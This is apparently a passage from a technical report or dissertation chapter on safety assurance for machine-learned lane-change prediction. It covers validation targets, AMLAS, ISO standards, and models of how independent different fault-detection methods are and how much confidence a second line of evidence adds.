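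A two-sample test can show that the data changed after a new sensor was introduced, but not whether the sensor or the traffic caused the change. A proof that allows for errors of up to one metre covers the new sensor only if the sensor's errors stay within that limit.

A misleading feature is probably the hardest of the five to find. Suppose the tracking software smooths a vehicle's path more strongly near the edge of the image, and more lane changes happen there. A network could learn to use the smoothing. Comparing the training and test recordings would not reveal this if both contain the smoothing. Setting groups of features to zero shows which ones the network relies on, though not always what they stand for. The detector does not receive the distances to other vehicles, so it cannot misuse them, but the smoothing would affect its other inputs.

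Only two of the fifteen cells contain "found", and three rows have none. The marks are also judgements, because De Candido did not plant known faults and count how many each check revealed.

### Incomplete rows and missing pass marks

The table's five rows cover only the causes that someone thought of. Whether a sixth is missing depends on what the function has to do. A motorcyclist riding between two lanes is outside its task if it has to predict only cars and lorries. If it has to predict every vehicle, the table needs a row for rare road users, and all three cells in that row might be "missed". More checks cannot settle which vehicles the function has to predict, because that is a decision about the requirements.

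Even a careful list can be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. After it was deployed, a hazard emerged that the engineers had not identified during design. The system could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the tissue. A table drawn up before deployment would have had no row for this hazard, and a test that counted correct classifications would have recorded these cases as successes.

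Without requirements, the cells also have no pass marks. For example, whether labels can be half a second late depends on what the function must do. If it must warn at least two seconds before the vehicle crosses the lane marking, the delay is a serious fault, because a warning that appears to come two seconds early comes only 1.5 seconds before the real crossing. If the function only needs to recognise lane changes in progress, the same delay may be tolerable. The engineer cannot derive a pass mark for the clustering index, because no known rule converts an index of 0.8 into a rate of missed lane changes.

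Human drivers' performance could supply a missing target, but estimates of it can differ widely. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe the search for a target for software that detects obstacles on railway tracks. Assuming that a train driver makes one error in a thousand hours, the software has to meet a demanding target. But other researchers found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance of detecting an obstacle and reacting in time. The German project safe.trAIn considered a failure probability of 1 per cent per demand appropriate. The same test results could therefore meet one of these targets but not another.

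### Which function is the evidence about?

De Candido's three kinds of check also examine different functions. The networks in the dataset comparison sort traffic into five classes, the networks in the feature checks sort it into seven, and the detector has three outputs and ignores other vehicles. De Candido reuses network designs such as CNN-I, but training CNN-I for seven classes instead of five produces a different function.

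The detector is the clearest case because it also has a different structure. Its readable rules are evidence about the detector, but they do not make the GRU or the transformer easier to understand. Likewise, compact clusters in the GRU do not show that the autoencoders work. A safety argument that used all three results would not be about any single function.

Evidence about the recordings carries over from one function to another more easily, though not automatically. If the labels in highD are accurate, every function trained on them benefits. But a shift matters only if it affects a function's inputs. The higher speeds in highD could affect both the detector and a network that uses the distances to other vehicles, but the larger gaps between vehicles can mislead only the network, because the detector never receives those distances.

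The dissertation reports no experiment that applies all three kinds of check to one trained function. The proposals for future work in its concluding chapter also come in three separate groups, though some proposals would bring the methods closer together. De Candido suggests building the detector from anomaly detectors that engineers have already validated in other ways. An engineer could also combine several network designs in an ensemble if they cluster the same windows differently. But each combination would be a new function and would need its own tests.

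A joint experiment would not be especially hard to set up. The engineer would make several faulty copies of one network's data, for instance one with late labels, one with noisier speeds and one without lorries, then retrain the network on each copy, run all the checks and record which faults each one reveals. This would produce a coverage table with measured entries, at least for the faults the engineer thought to plant. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) includes fault injection and mutation testing, which both plant faults, among the ways to learn the limits of each technique.

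### Contracts and validation targets

An argument can be organised around requirements or, like the coverage table, around causes of failure. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, organise their safety case for pedestrian detection around reasons why a function may deviate from what people intended. These include underspecification and the semantic gap, the difference between intended and specified behaviour. This structure suits learned functions because an engineer can name many causes of failure without being able to specify every correct output. But the argument still needs a main claim to which the causes are relevant.

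Burton and colleagues state that claim as a contract:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here I is the set of possible inputs, M is the trained model, A contains the assumptions about the surroundings, and G contains the guarantees. For the lane-change network, A might require a German motorway in daylight and six seconds of uninterrupted tracking, and G would define what counts as an acceptable prediction. No realistic network fulfils such a contract for every input, so the engineer claims only that the network fulfils it with at least a certain probability.

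*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines this probability by weighting each input by how often it occurs on the road. Nobody knows these weights exactly, so engineers count failures in a sample. The failure rate in the sample can differ greatly from the probability on the road. Suppose a network errs on 1 per cent of lane changes and 10 per cent of lane-keeping scenarios. On De Candido's balanced data, where two thirds of the scenarios are lane changes, it errs in 4 per cent of cases. With the original proportions of highD, where 87 per cent are lane keeping, it errs in almost 9 per cent.

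Because a measured failure rate is such uncertain evidence, Burton combines it with other measurements. The idea comes from a causal chain in which a limitation in the data or the model causes a weakness, certain inputs expose this weakness and produce a wrong output, and the rest of the system fails to correct it. For example, the recordings may contain too few lorries that change lanes slowly. The network then learns to treat slow sideways movement as lane keeping, and misses a lorry that moves over slowly on the road. The car is in danger if nothing else makes it leave a larger gap.

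Burton divides the evidence into four categories, and most of De Candido's results fit into them:

| Category | Examples from the lane-change task |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Accuracy and F1 score on test windows |
| Evaluation of weaknesses in the model | Clustering of embeddings, proofs about small errors |
| Measures during operation | Rejection of doubtful outputs |
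| Measures during design | Choice of training data, fine-tuning for a new country |

According to Burton, no category is typically sufficient alone. Each measurement Eₖ has a validation target VTₖ, and the argument joins them as follows:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and E₂ ≥ VT₂ and … and Eₙ ≥ VTₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC,

where λ is the failure rate and AC is the required probability of success. The word "and" makes this a complementary argument. The arrow does not stand for a proof. It is an inductive inference, and Burton calls it a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible.

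The leap is particularly large for the features. Burton warns that methods for looking inside a network may not directly measure properties that lead to errors, although they can increase confidence in other analyses. De Candido's clustering index seems to fit this supporting role. It can help an engineer decide where to test more, but a high index value cannot replace a low failure rate.

For measures during operation, Burton adds a target for diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that the measure detects. De Candido's results show that this figure can be misleading by itself. After ordinary training, diagnostic coverage was about 67 per cent for the multi-channel CNN-II with the Euclidean rejection rule, and only about 22 per cent for the GRU at its low rejection rate. The Euclidean rule achieved the higher coverage by rejecting more than half of all outputs. The engineer therefore needs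 a second requirement for how often the function must give an answer.

Burton also analyses part of a pedestrian detection function in a table similar to the coverage table. Each row lists a type of error, a weakness, its cause, possible countermeasures and a metric for each countermeasure. In one row for missed pedestrians, the weakness is poor generalisation and the cause is an incomplete specification. The countermeasures are a balanced training set, which the engineer measures by its coverage of the operational design domain, and a comparison with data from other sensors. These entries are more useful than "found" or "missed" because they tell the engineer what to measure. But somebody still has to set the critical range, the number of images and the required detection rate for the particular car.

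### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

Even if every measurement reaches its target, a reviewer can question how well the measurements support the safety argument. Burton and colleagues propose asking whether the samples can reveal the relevant faults, whether they represent the conditions of use, whether the measurement is related to the performance the contract requires, and whether one can extrapolate from the samples to other inputs.

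Faults found with an ordinary test set are clearly relevant, because the inputs are realistic. But the test set probably has the same biases as the training set, and it may not reveal specific weaknesses or a lack of robustness. An analysis of small changes to an image can cover every change within a limited region, but its results depend on which images the engineer starts from, and it is unclear how they relate to overall performance. The two techniques have partly different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both, but even together they do not provide a sound basis for extrapolation.

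One experiment by Burton and colleagues comes close to using two checks jointly. They trained a network to detect pedestrians and looked for internal features that respond to the lower half of the body. They then covered this half in 383 street images from Munich. Ten selected features had been active for 80 to 85 per cent of pedestrians, but only for 5 to 25 per cent once the lower half was covered. Including some partly hidden people in the test data is therefore not enough, because the result may depend on which part of the body is hidden.

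The experiment does not show how much safer the network would become. Burton and colleagues chose features that responded to the lower body, so they could expect activity to fall, and they report that activity rather than the number of pedestrians the network missed. Still, the experiment is a good model for combining methods, because a check on the features leads to a specific change in the test data, and the engineer can then measure the effect on the failure rate. For lane changes, the engineer could look for features that respond to sideways speed and then collect examples of drivers who move over unusually slowly.

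Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, apply a distinction between doubts about context, evidence and inference. For the claim that rejecting distant embeddings protects the car from unfamiliar traffic, the context includes the assumption that such traffic occurs and causes errors. De Candido's results support the assumption that it causes errors, since the networks trained on highD mostly failed on NGSIM. The evidence would be a test in which the rule rejects unfamiliar traffic, but De Candido reports none. The inference is that rejecting this traffic lowers the failure rate of the whole car, which also depends on what the car does without a prediction. A convincing test would remove the doubt about the evidence but not about the inference.

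Burton and Herd also distinguish four levels of uncertainty, and the lane-change task has examples of all of them:

- Two drivers behind slow lorries may behave differently although everything measured about them is the same. The engineer can express this randomness as a rate.
- A limited number of test windows makes the measured rate imprecise. A statistical confidence interval shows by how much.
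- The windows may not include all the relevant traffic. A narrow confidence interval does not reveal this.
- The engineer may be wrong about which conditions are relevant at all. At this level, reliable numbers are no longer possible and the engineer has to rely largely on judgement.

Missing requirements mainly create the last kind of uncertainty. A million more test windows from the same roads would make the measured rate more precise but would not show that the coverage table has all the rows it needs.

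Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if either the task and its surroundings or the system itself is well understood. If both are highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods. The lane-change task probably falls in the first case, because a motorway is a fairly simple environment and the network's inputs have known meanings. But if the manufacturer extended the function to city streets with cyclists and delivery vans, the surroundings would become much harder to describe, and the network would remain just as hard to understand. Burton and Herd recommend starting under restricted conditions and relaxing them as evidence from operation accumulates.

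### AMLAS and the derivation of requirements

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) organises the argument around requirements. Its developers published it as a guide in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues describe it in their 2025 article. Its six stages cover the argument's scope, the requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument, which engineers fill in with the claims and evidence for their own system. They return to earlier stages when later ones reveal problems.

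AMLAS mainly helps an engineer with missing requirements by addressing them before turning to the data. In the road-sign detection example, the engineers start with how many stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles. They then derive three requirements from how many signs the car will meet, how many camera images it takes of each and how much distance it needs to stop. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of images, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1 per cent of images, and locate each sign to within 1.2 metres.

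The same method could set the pass marks for the lane-change network. Suppose another vehicle moves into the car's lane ten times an hour, and the manufacturer accepts one emergency braking caused by a missed prediction every 100 hours. If every missed prediction led to emergency braking, the network could miss only one in 1,000 of these manoeuvres. A network that correctly predicted 99 of 100 would cause ten times the accepted number of emergency brakings. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer could measure how often the manoeuvres happen and defend the accepted rate of braking in public, whereas it could not justify a required clustering index in either way.

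The derivation can still go wrong in the last step, when engineers turn a requirement into a metric. Paterson and colleagues translate the three requirements for stop signs into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct and how well the detected positions fit. Since a good result on one can offset a poor result on another, the engineers must show separately that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. Pooling the images can also hide signs that the detector always misses. If 100 signs each appear in the same number of images, a detector that always finds 95 of them and never finds the other five has a detection rate of 95 per cent, but the car will drive past those five signs.

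Paterson and colleagues list two open questions: how to choose precise metrics and how to justify the criteria for data. So although AMLAS shows an engineer where each requirement belongs and which claims depend on it, the engineer still has to find the requirement and justify its numerical value.

Thomas and Conrad describe how splitting the operational design domain into many small domains can also recover some of the missing requirements. In one such domain, a car at 120 km/h might come up behind a lorry at 80 km/h, with the left lane free. Engineers can state the expected behaviour for this situation, check that the recordings include enough examples, and test the network on it separately. The requirement would still have to be a rate, but a much more specific one. The method makes each part of the task clearer, but somebody still has to show that the small domains together cover the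 whole operational design domain.

### Standards for machine learning

The most relevant document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Thomas and Conrad, it addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components. It complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It gives generic guidance on architectures, such as how to combine a learned component with others, but engineers have to adapt this guidance to the hazards of their application.

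ISO 21448 allows combined evidence. Burton explains that engineers have to set acceptance criteria and then choose validation targets to show that the system meets them, and one criterion may need several targets. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 report on automated driving, recommended combining qualitative and quantitative arguments. Neither document gives a lane-change engineer a formula for weighing a clustering index against an error rate.

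When Thomas and Conrad reviewed the field in early 2025, they found no universally accepted rules for safety-critical learned systems in any industry. The railway software standard EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on how to certify it. A joint European and American aviation standard, due at the end of 2024, had not yet appeared. An engineer therefore could not justify a combination of methods simply by citing a rule.

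Aviation researchers have also proposed replacing detailed lists of objectives with three overarching properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the developers must show that they have understood what the system should do, that it does this, and that it has no unacceptable side effects. For the lane-change network, the checks on data, features and design would mostly support correctness and innocuity. To show intent, someone would still have to decide how early the network must warn, for which vehicles, and how often it may be wrong.

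## How independent are the methods of each other?

The checks on data, features and design each miss some faults, and combining them helps less if they miss the same ones. Two methods are independent if the chance that one misses a fault does not depend on whether the other has missed it. If two independent methods each miss 10 per cent of faults, together they miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Most real methods have something in common, such as the labels, so the share that both miss can be much higher than 1 per cent. Two methods are partially independent if they share some, but not all, of their assumptions, data or blind spots. This term covers everything from near duplicates to methods with almost nothing in common, so an engineer still has to find out how often both miss the same fault.

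### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known evidence on this question concerns programs, not validation methods. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. This helps only to the extent that the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

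Students wrote 27 programs for the same task, a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Nine of the programs were written at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

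Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of these. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 cases in which at least two failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision used here. Another part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 coincided with failures of the first.

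Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming objected that a better development process could keep failures independent. Extra programs can still improve reliability when failures are dependent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models can write many versions cheaply. However, if one model writes all the versions, it may repeat its mistakes.

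### Easy and hard faults

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of x. For a flight control system, landing in turbulent wind is presumably more difficult than level flight in calm air. If one picks two programs at random, both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². For an input X that is also random,

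P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)),

where E is the average and Var the variance over all inputs. The squared average is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. So if one program has failed, the input was probably a difficult one, and the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the two programmers have never met.

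Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work in different ways and may therefore find different inputs difficult. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied it to methods that look for faults in a single program. Let a(i) be the probability that method A misses fault i, and b(i) the same for method B. If, for any particular fault, the two methods miss it independently of each other, then for a fault drawn at random

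P(both miss) = E[a(i) b(i)] = E[a(i)] · E[b(i)] + Cov(a, b).

The joint miss rate, the rate at which methods A and B both miss a fault, is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across faults. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch the faults that the other misses.

Suppose that A and B each miss 10 per cent of faults on average.

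| How the misses are spread | Product of averages | Covariance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault is equally hard | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| The same tenth of the faults is hard for both | 1% | +5.76 points | 6.76% |
| Each is strong on the half where the other is weak | 1% | −0.64 points | 0.36% |

In the middle row, each method misses 2 per cent of the easy nine tenths and 82 per cent of the hard tenth, so the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676. In the last row, each method misses 2 per cent of one half and 18 per cent of the other, and the two methods are weak on opposite halves, so the chance that both miss any given fault is 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036. Out of 1,000 faults, the methods in the first pair would both miss about 68, and those in the second pair about 4. All four methods have the same detection rate, so an engineer who knows only those rates can't tell which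 pair is better.

The formula also covers using one method twice, if each round involves fresh random choices, such as a new sample of test windows. In the last row of the table, two rounds of A would miss 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 1.64 per cent of the faults, more than four times as many as one round each of A and B. Littlewood and colleagues prove that whenever two rounds of A would do as well as two rounds of B, one round of each does better, unless A and B have the same miss rate for every fault. In the middle row their miss rates are the same, so replacing the second round of A with a round of B gains nothing.

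Counting faults can still mislead about safety, because some faults cause many more failures than others. Suppose the hard tenth of faults in the middle row causes half of all failures, and engineers remove every fault found. After method A, 42 per cent of the original failure rate remains. After both methods, 34 per cent remains, even though they found 93 per cent of the faults.

### Checkers and testers on a railway program

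Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers had visited signalling contractors and noticed that people who read the code typically found different faults from people who tested it. But the two activities were not independent on site, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers moved to a laboratory. They trained one group of computer science students to check code and another to run tests. Each student examined two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults taken from those seen at the contractors. The final data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

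The testers and the checkers had trouble with different faults. Ninety-four per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of the checkers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of the checkers and 28 per cent of the testers missed another.

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
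| One checker and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One checker and one tester, from the model | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In both programs the mixed pair did best, although checkers were better than testers on average. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, so a mixed pair can be worth having even when it does worse than it would if the methods were independent. In program 2 the covariance was negative, and the mixed pair did almost four percentage points better than independent methods would have.

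These results are encouraging for combining methods, but the evidence is thin. With eight faults per program, one or two unusual faults could change the sign of the covariance. The figures for pairs are calculated by multiplying the two groups' miss rates for each fault, which assumes that the checker and the tester work separately. The researchers also chose only faults that both methods could in principle detect. An experiment of this kind therefore leaves out the most worrying faults for a lane-change network, which are those that none of the methods can detect.

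### What the lane-change methods share

An engineer who has no measurements can at least list what the methods have in common. For De Candido's three kinds of check, the list looks like this:

| | Checks on data | Checks on features | Checks on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | highD and NGSIM | highD | highD |
| Lane-change labels | Sort scenarios by manoeuvre | Train the networks and score the clusters | Select training data, set thresholds and score the detector |
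| Trained function | Separate classifiers | Seven-class networks | Three autoencoders |
| Assumption about use | Complete tracks | Complete tracks | Complete tracks |
| People | De Candido, Utschick and one other | De Candido, Utschick and four others | De Candido, Utschick and one other |

The checks on data have some protection against faults in the highD recordings, because they compare the recordings with NGSIM, which comes from different tracking software. The other two kinds of check have no such outside reference.

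Labels are a shared weak point even when nobody has made a mistake. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, notes that labels can be wrong or uncertain, or concern cases that the labelling rules did not foresee. De Candido's scheme labels a driver who starts to move over and then turns back as having kept their lane. Perhaps a good function should warn about this driver, but both the clustering index and the detector's F1 score would count the warning as an error. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, describe a similar link between formal proof and testing, since anyone who doubts the specification has reason to doubt the test oracle too.

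The trained function is the only item the methods don't share. In a real safety argument, they would all have to check the same function, so a peculiarity of its training could affect several checks at once.

All three methods assume complete tracks. De Candido uses only scenarios in which the vehicle stays in view for a minimum time, for example six seconds, so none of the checks shows what happens just after a vehicle first appears. The recordings were also made from drones and tall buildings, while an automated car's sensors are near the height of the road. Hoss gives the example of a lorry that hides a cyclist from the car but not from a drone. On the motorway, a lorry could hide the vehicle ahead of the one the car is tracking. If the software treats the hidden vehicle as absent, it enters a distance of 200 metres, and the network may fail to predict a lane change. The autoencoder detector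 does not use this distance, but it also fails if the lorry hides the tracked vehicle itself.

Recording and labelling new traffic with the car's own sensors would not entirely solve this. Hoss points out that if the reference data come from the same sensors as the function's input, the test cannot reveal the limits of those sensors. An engineer could instead film the traffic around the test car with a drone, and use the car's data as input and the drone's as the reference. The engineer would then have to align the two recordings in space and time, which introduces its own errors.

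De Candido and Wolfgang Utschick are authors of all four papers behind the methods. That is normal for a dissertation, but an assumption that seems obvious to both of them could enter every check. Involving more people does not automatically solve the problem. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, the world's physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their results despite their diversity.

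Separating people can also make errors harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report in their 2001 review that Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 aircraft because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. In a lane-change project, someone studying rejected windows may discover wrong labels, which the people who check the data need to know about. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the probability models to teams that share things such as test cases or corrections to the specification, and find that sharing can help as well as harm. If all three checks use the same corrected labels, each becomes more accurate, but any error in the correction affects all of them.

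### One common blind spot

The coverage table of five causes of failure and three kinds of check gives a rough idea of the effect this sharing might have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "found" means a 10 per cent chance of missing the cause, "partly found" 50 per cent and "missed" 90 per cent, and that all five causes are equally common. On average, the checks on data then miss 58 per cent, those on features 42 per cent and those on design 66 per cent. If they were independent, all three together would miss 16.1 per cent. Multiplying the three chances for each cause and averaging over the causes gives 13.3 per cent, which is lower because the checks' weaknesses fall partly on different causes.

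Adding the row for rare road users, with "missed" in all three cells, raises the joint miss rate to 23.2 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent if the methods were independent. Before this row was added, the combination did better than independent methods would, and now it does worse. The covariance therefore depends on both the methods and the list of faults, and an engineer who leaves out the faults that no method can detect will overestimate the benefit of combining methods.

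### Measuring overlap with planted faults

A team can replace the invented numbers with measurements by planting known faults, as the railway researchers did. The joint experiment proposed earlier, with a lane-change network retrained on faulty copies of its data, would also measure overlap if the team proceeds as follows:

1. Collect faults from earlier projects, such as distances left in feet, and sort them into classes.
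2. Plant only one fault in each copy, and add some networks without planted faults as controls.
3. Decide in advance which result of each check counts as a detection. Have different people run the checks, without telling them which networks are faulty or what the others have found.
4. Repeat each check with fresh random choices. Record how often each one misses each fault, and how often they miss it together.

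The controls are necessary because a check could catch every fault simply by rejecting every network. They also show how many more sound networks are rejected when checks are combined. If two independent checks each reject 5 per cent of sound networks, a team that discards any network failing either check will discard 9.75 per cent of the sound ones. Recording joint misses is a direct test of the formula's assumption that the methods miss any particular fault independently.

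The number of faults matters more than the number of repetitions. If two methods each miss 10 per cent of 16 planted faults, the team should expect 0.2 joint misses if the methods are independent and 1.1 if the same tenth of faults is hard for both. This difference is too small to be useful. With 100 faults, the expected numbers are 1 and 6.8. If the team then infers overlap whenever both methods miss at least four of the same faults, it will raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of experiments with independent methods and detect the shared weakness in about 91 per cent of experiments where it exists. A team can therefore detect serious overlap with a practical number of faults. It is much harder to show that two methods complement each other, meaning that they have fewer joint misses than independent methods would. Even with 1,000 faults, the team would see about 4 joint misses instead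 of the 10 expected under independence, so it will rarely have enough data to make this claim.

Individual faults seldom recur from one project to the next, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating miss rates for classes of faults. In the railway experiment, four of the 16 faults concerned the coding of train routes. Checkers missed 70 per cent of these and testers missed 29 per cent. For the other 12 faults, the figures were 33 and 55 per cent. Using these rates and the sizes of the two classes, the model predicts that a checker and a tester together miss 18.8 per cent of the faults. The data for individual faults give 18.9 per cent. A team could apply the same miss rates to a new program by estimating how common each class of fault is in it.

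This shortcut treats all faults in a class as equally hard to find, which makes repetition look better than it is. Littlewood and colleagues consider a new program in which half the faults concern train routes. Under the shortcut, two testers would do slightly better than a mixed pair, missing 19.2 per cent of the faults compared with 19.4 per cent. But if the faults within each class vary in difficulty as much as they did in the experiment, two testers would miss about 23 per cent, and the mixed pair would again be clearly better.

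Planted faults may also be easier to find than the faults that remain in a finished network. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary tests may catch most of the mistakes that only one programmer makes, but miss those that many people make. In the example where the same tenth of all faults is hard for both methods, these hard faults make up 82 per cent of the faults that method A misses. Method B misses 10 per cent of all faults, but 68 per cent of those that A has missed. The team should therefore run its usual accuracy tests on the faulty networks first and measure overlap only on those that pass. A network trained on scrambled labels would fail these tests, but one trained on data without lorries might pass them.

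## How much confidence does a second line of evidence add?

An engineer who knows how often two methods miss the same fault still has to decide how far to believe a claim about the finished system. Safety researchers express this belief as confidence, the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true. Doubt is one minus that probability. A line of evidence, or "argument leg" in the literature, is a body of evidence and assumptions that supports a claim by itself. If tests leave a doubt of 10 per cent and a formal proof also leaves 10 per cent, the engineer needs to know how much doubt remains after both.

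Bloomfield and Littlewood call two lines of evidence independent if one can multiply their doubts, so that two lines with 90 per cent confidence each, and therefore 10 per cent doubt, leave 1 per cent doubt together, or 99 per cent confidence. They consider such independence unlikely in practice. Someone who learns that the tests did not represent real use has reason to doubt the specification too, because both mistakes suggest that the engineers do not understand the system well.

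In one example, tests would give 90 per cent confidence if their assumptions held, and a proof would give certainty. Each line of evidence has a 10 per cent chance of resting on false assumptions, in which case it provides no confidence. Confidence is then 81 per cent from the tests alone and 90 per cent from the proof alone. Together they give 98.1 per cent if the two sets of assumptions fail independently. If the assumptions always fail together, the tests add nothing to the proof's 90 per cent. Running more tests would not help, because no number of tests could remove the doubt about the assumptions.

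### Littlewood and Wright's model

Littlewood and Wright developed this idea into a fuller model in 2007. The model combines two lines of evidence for the claim that a protection system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). In the testing line, engineers run the system on many demands and observe no failure. In the verification line, they prove that the program meets its formal specification. The test results support the claim only if the test oracle is correct, and the proof does so only if the specification is correct.

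The model is a Bayesian network, which records which uncertain quantities directly affect which others.

| Quantity | Directly affected by |
|---|---|
| Is the specification correct? | Nothing else in the network |
| Is the oracle correct? | Specification |
| Probability of failure on a demand | Specification |
| Test result | Probability of failure, oracle |
| Verification result | Probability of failure, specification |
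| Is the claim accepted? | Test result, verification result |

The specification affects both lines of evidence. If it is wrong, the verification is worthless and the system is more likely to be faulty. The test oracle is probably wrong too, since people often derive it from the same understanding of the task.

Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any system passes verification if the specification is wrong, and passes every test if the oracle is wrong. If the oracle is correct, a system that fails with probability s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If the specification is correct, verification can still make mistakes, but only with small probabilities that the assessor chooses. Littlewood and Wright also assume that the test demands represent real use perfectly, which is not cautious and which they themselves call unrealistic.

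The formula multiplies these probabilities and adds up the four combinations of a right or wrong specification z with a right or wrong oracle o:

P(s and both lines succeed) = Σ P(z, o) · P(s | z) · P(verified | s, z) · P(no failures | s, o).

The doubt is the part of this total that belongs to systems with s above 0.001, divided by the whole total.

### One hundred systems

The paper's simplest case can be illustrated with 100 imaginary systems, 20 of which have a wrong specification. Half of the 80 systems with a correct specification are perfect, meaning that they never fail, compared with only a fifth of the other 20. Verification makes no mistakes if the specification is correct. Each system that passes verification then faces 4,602 tests. Passing that many would give 99 per cent confidence in the claim if the oracle were perfect and there were no other evidence.

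Flawed systems differ in how often they fail, and the share with a failure probability above s is (1 − s)⁹⁹⁹. The claim counts a system as unsafe if its failure probability is above 0.001, so 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 36.8 per cent, of flawed systems are unsafe. If the oracle is right, a flawed system passes all 4,602 tests with an average probability of 999/(999 + 4,602), or 17.8 per cent. The more often a system fails, the less likely it is to pass, so only 0.999⁵⁶⁰¹, or 0.37 per cent, of the flawed systems that pass are unsafe.

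The last two columns of the table differ in whether the oracle is right or wrong for the 20 systems with a wrong specification.

| | Systems | Pass verification | Pass both, oracle right | Pass both, oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right specification, perfect | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Right specification, flawed | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, perfect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong specification, flawed | 16 | 16 | 2.85 | 16 |
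| Total that pass | | 60 | 46.85 | 60 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | | 5.89 | 0.0105 | 5.89 |

If the oracle is right, the doubt is 0.0105/46.85, or 0.00022. If it is wrong, the doubt is 5.89/60, or 0.098, which is more than 400 times as high. Verification without any testing would also leave a doubt of 0.098, so the 4,602 tests add no confidence if a wrong specification always comes with a wrong oracle.

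Even a modest chance of a shared error matters. If the oracle is wrong for a share w of the systems with a wrong specification, the doubt is

(0.0105 (1 − w) + 5.89 w) / (46.85 (1 − w) + 60 w).

With w = 0.1, the doubt is 0.012, over fifty times what it would be with an oracle that is always right. An engineer would therefore learn more by finding out whether the specification and the oracle could be wrong together than by running another few thousand tests.

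### How large is the gain?

Littlewood and Wright also give a more favourable example, in which verification can be wrong. The doubt is 0.12 after verification alone, 0.12 after testing alone and 0.045 after both. The second line of evidence removes almost two thirds of the remaining doubt. Multiplying the two single-method doubts would give 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144, less than a third of the correct figure.

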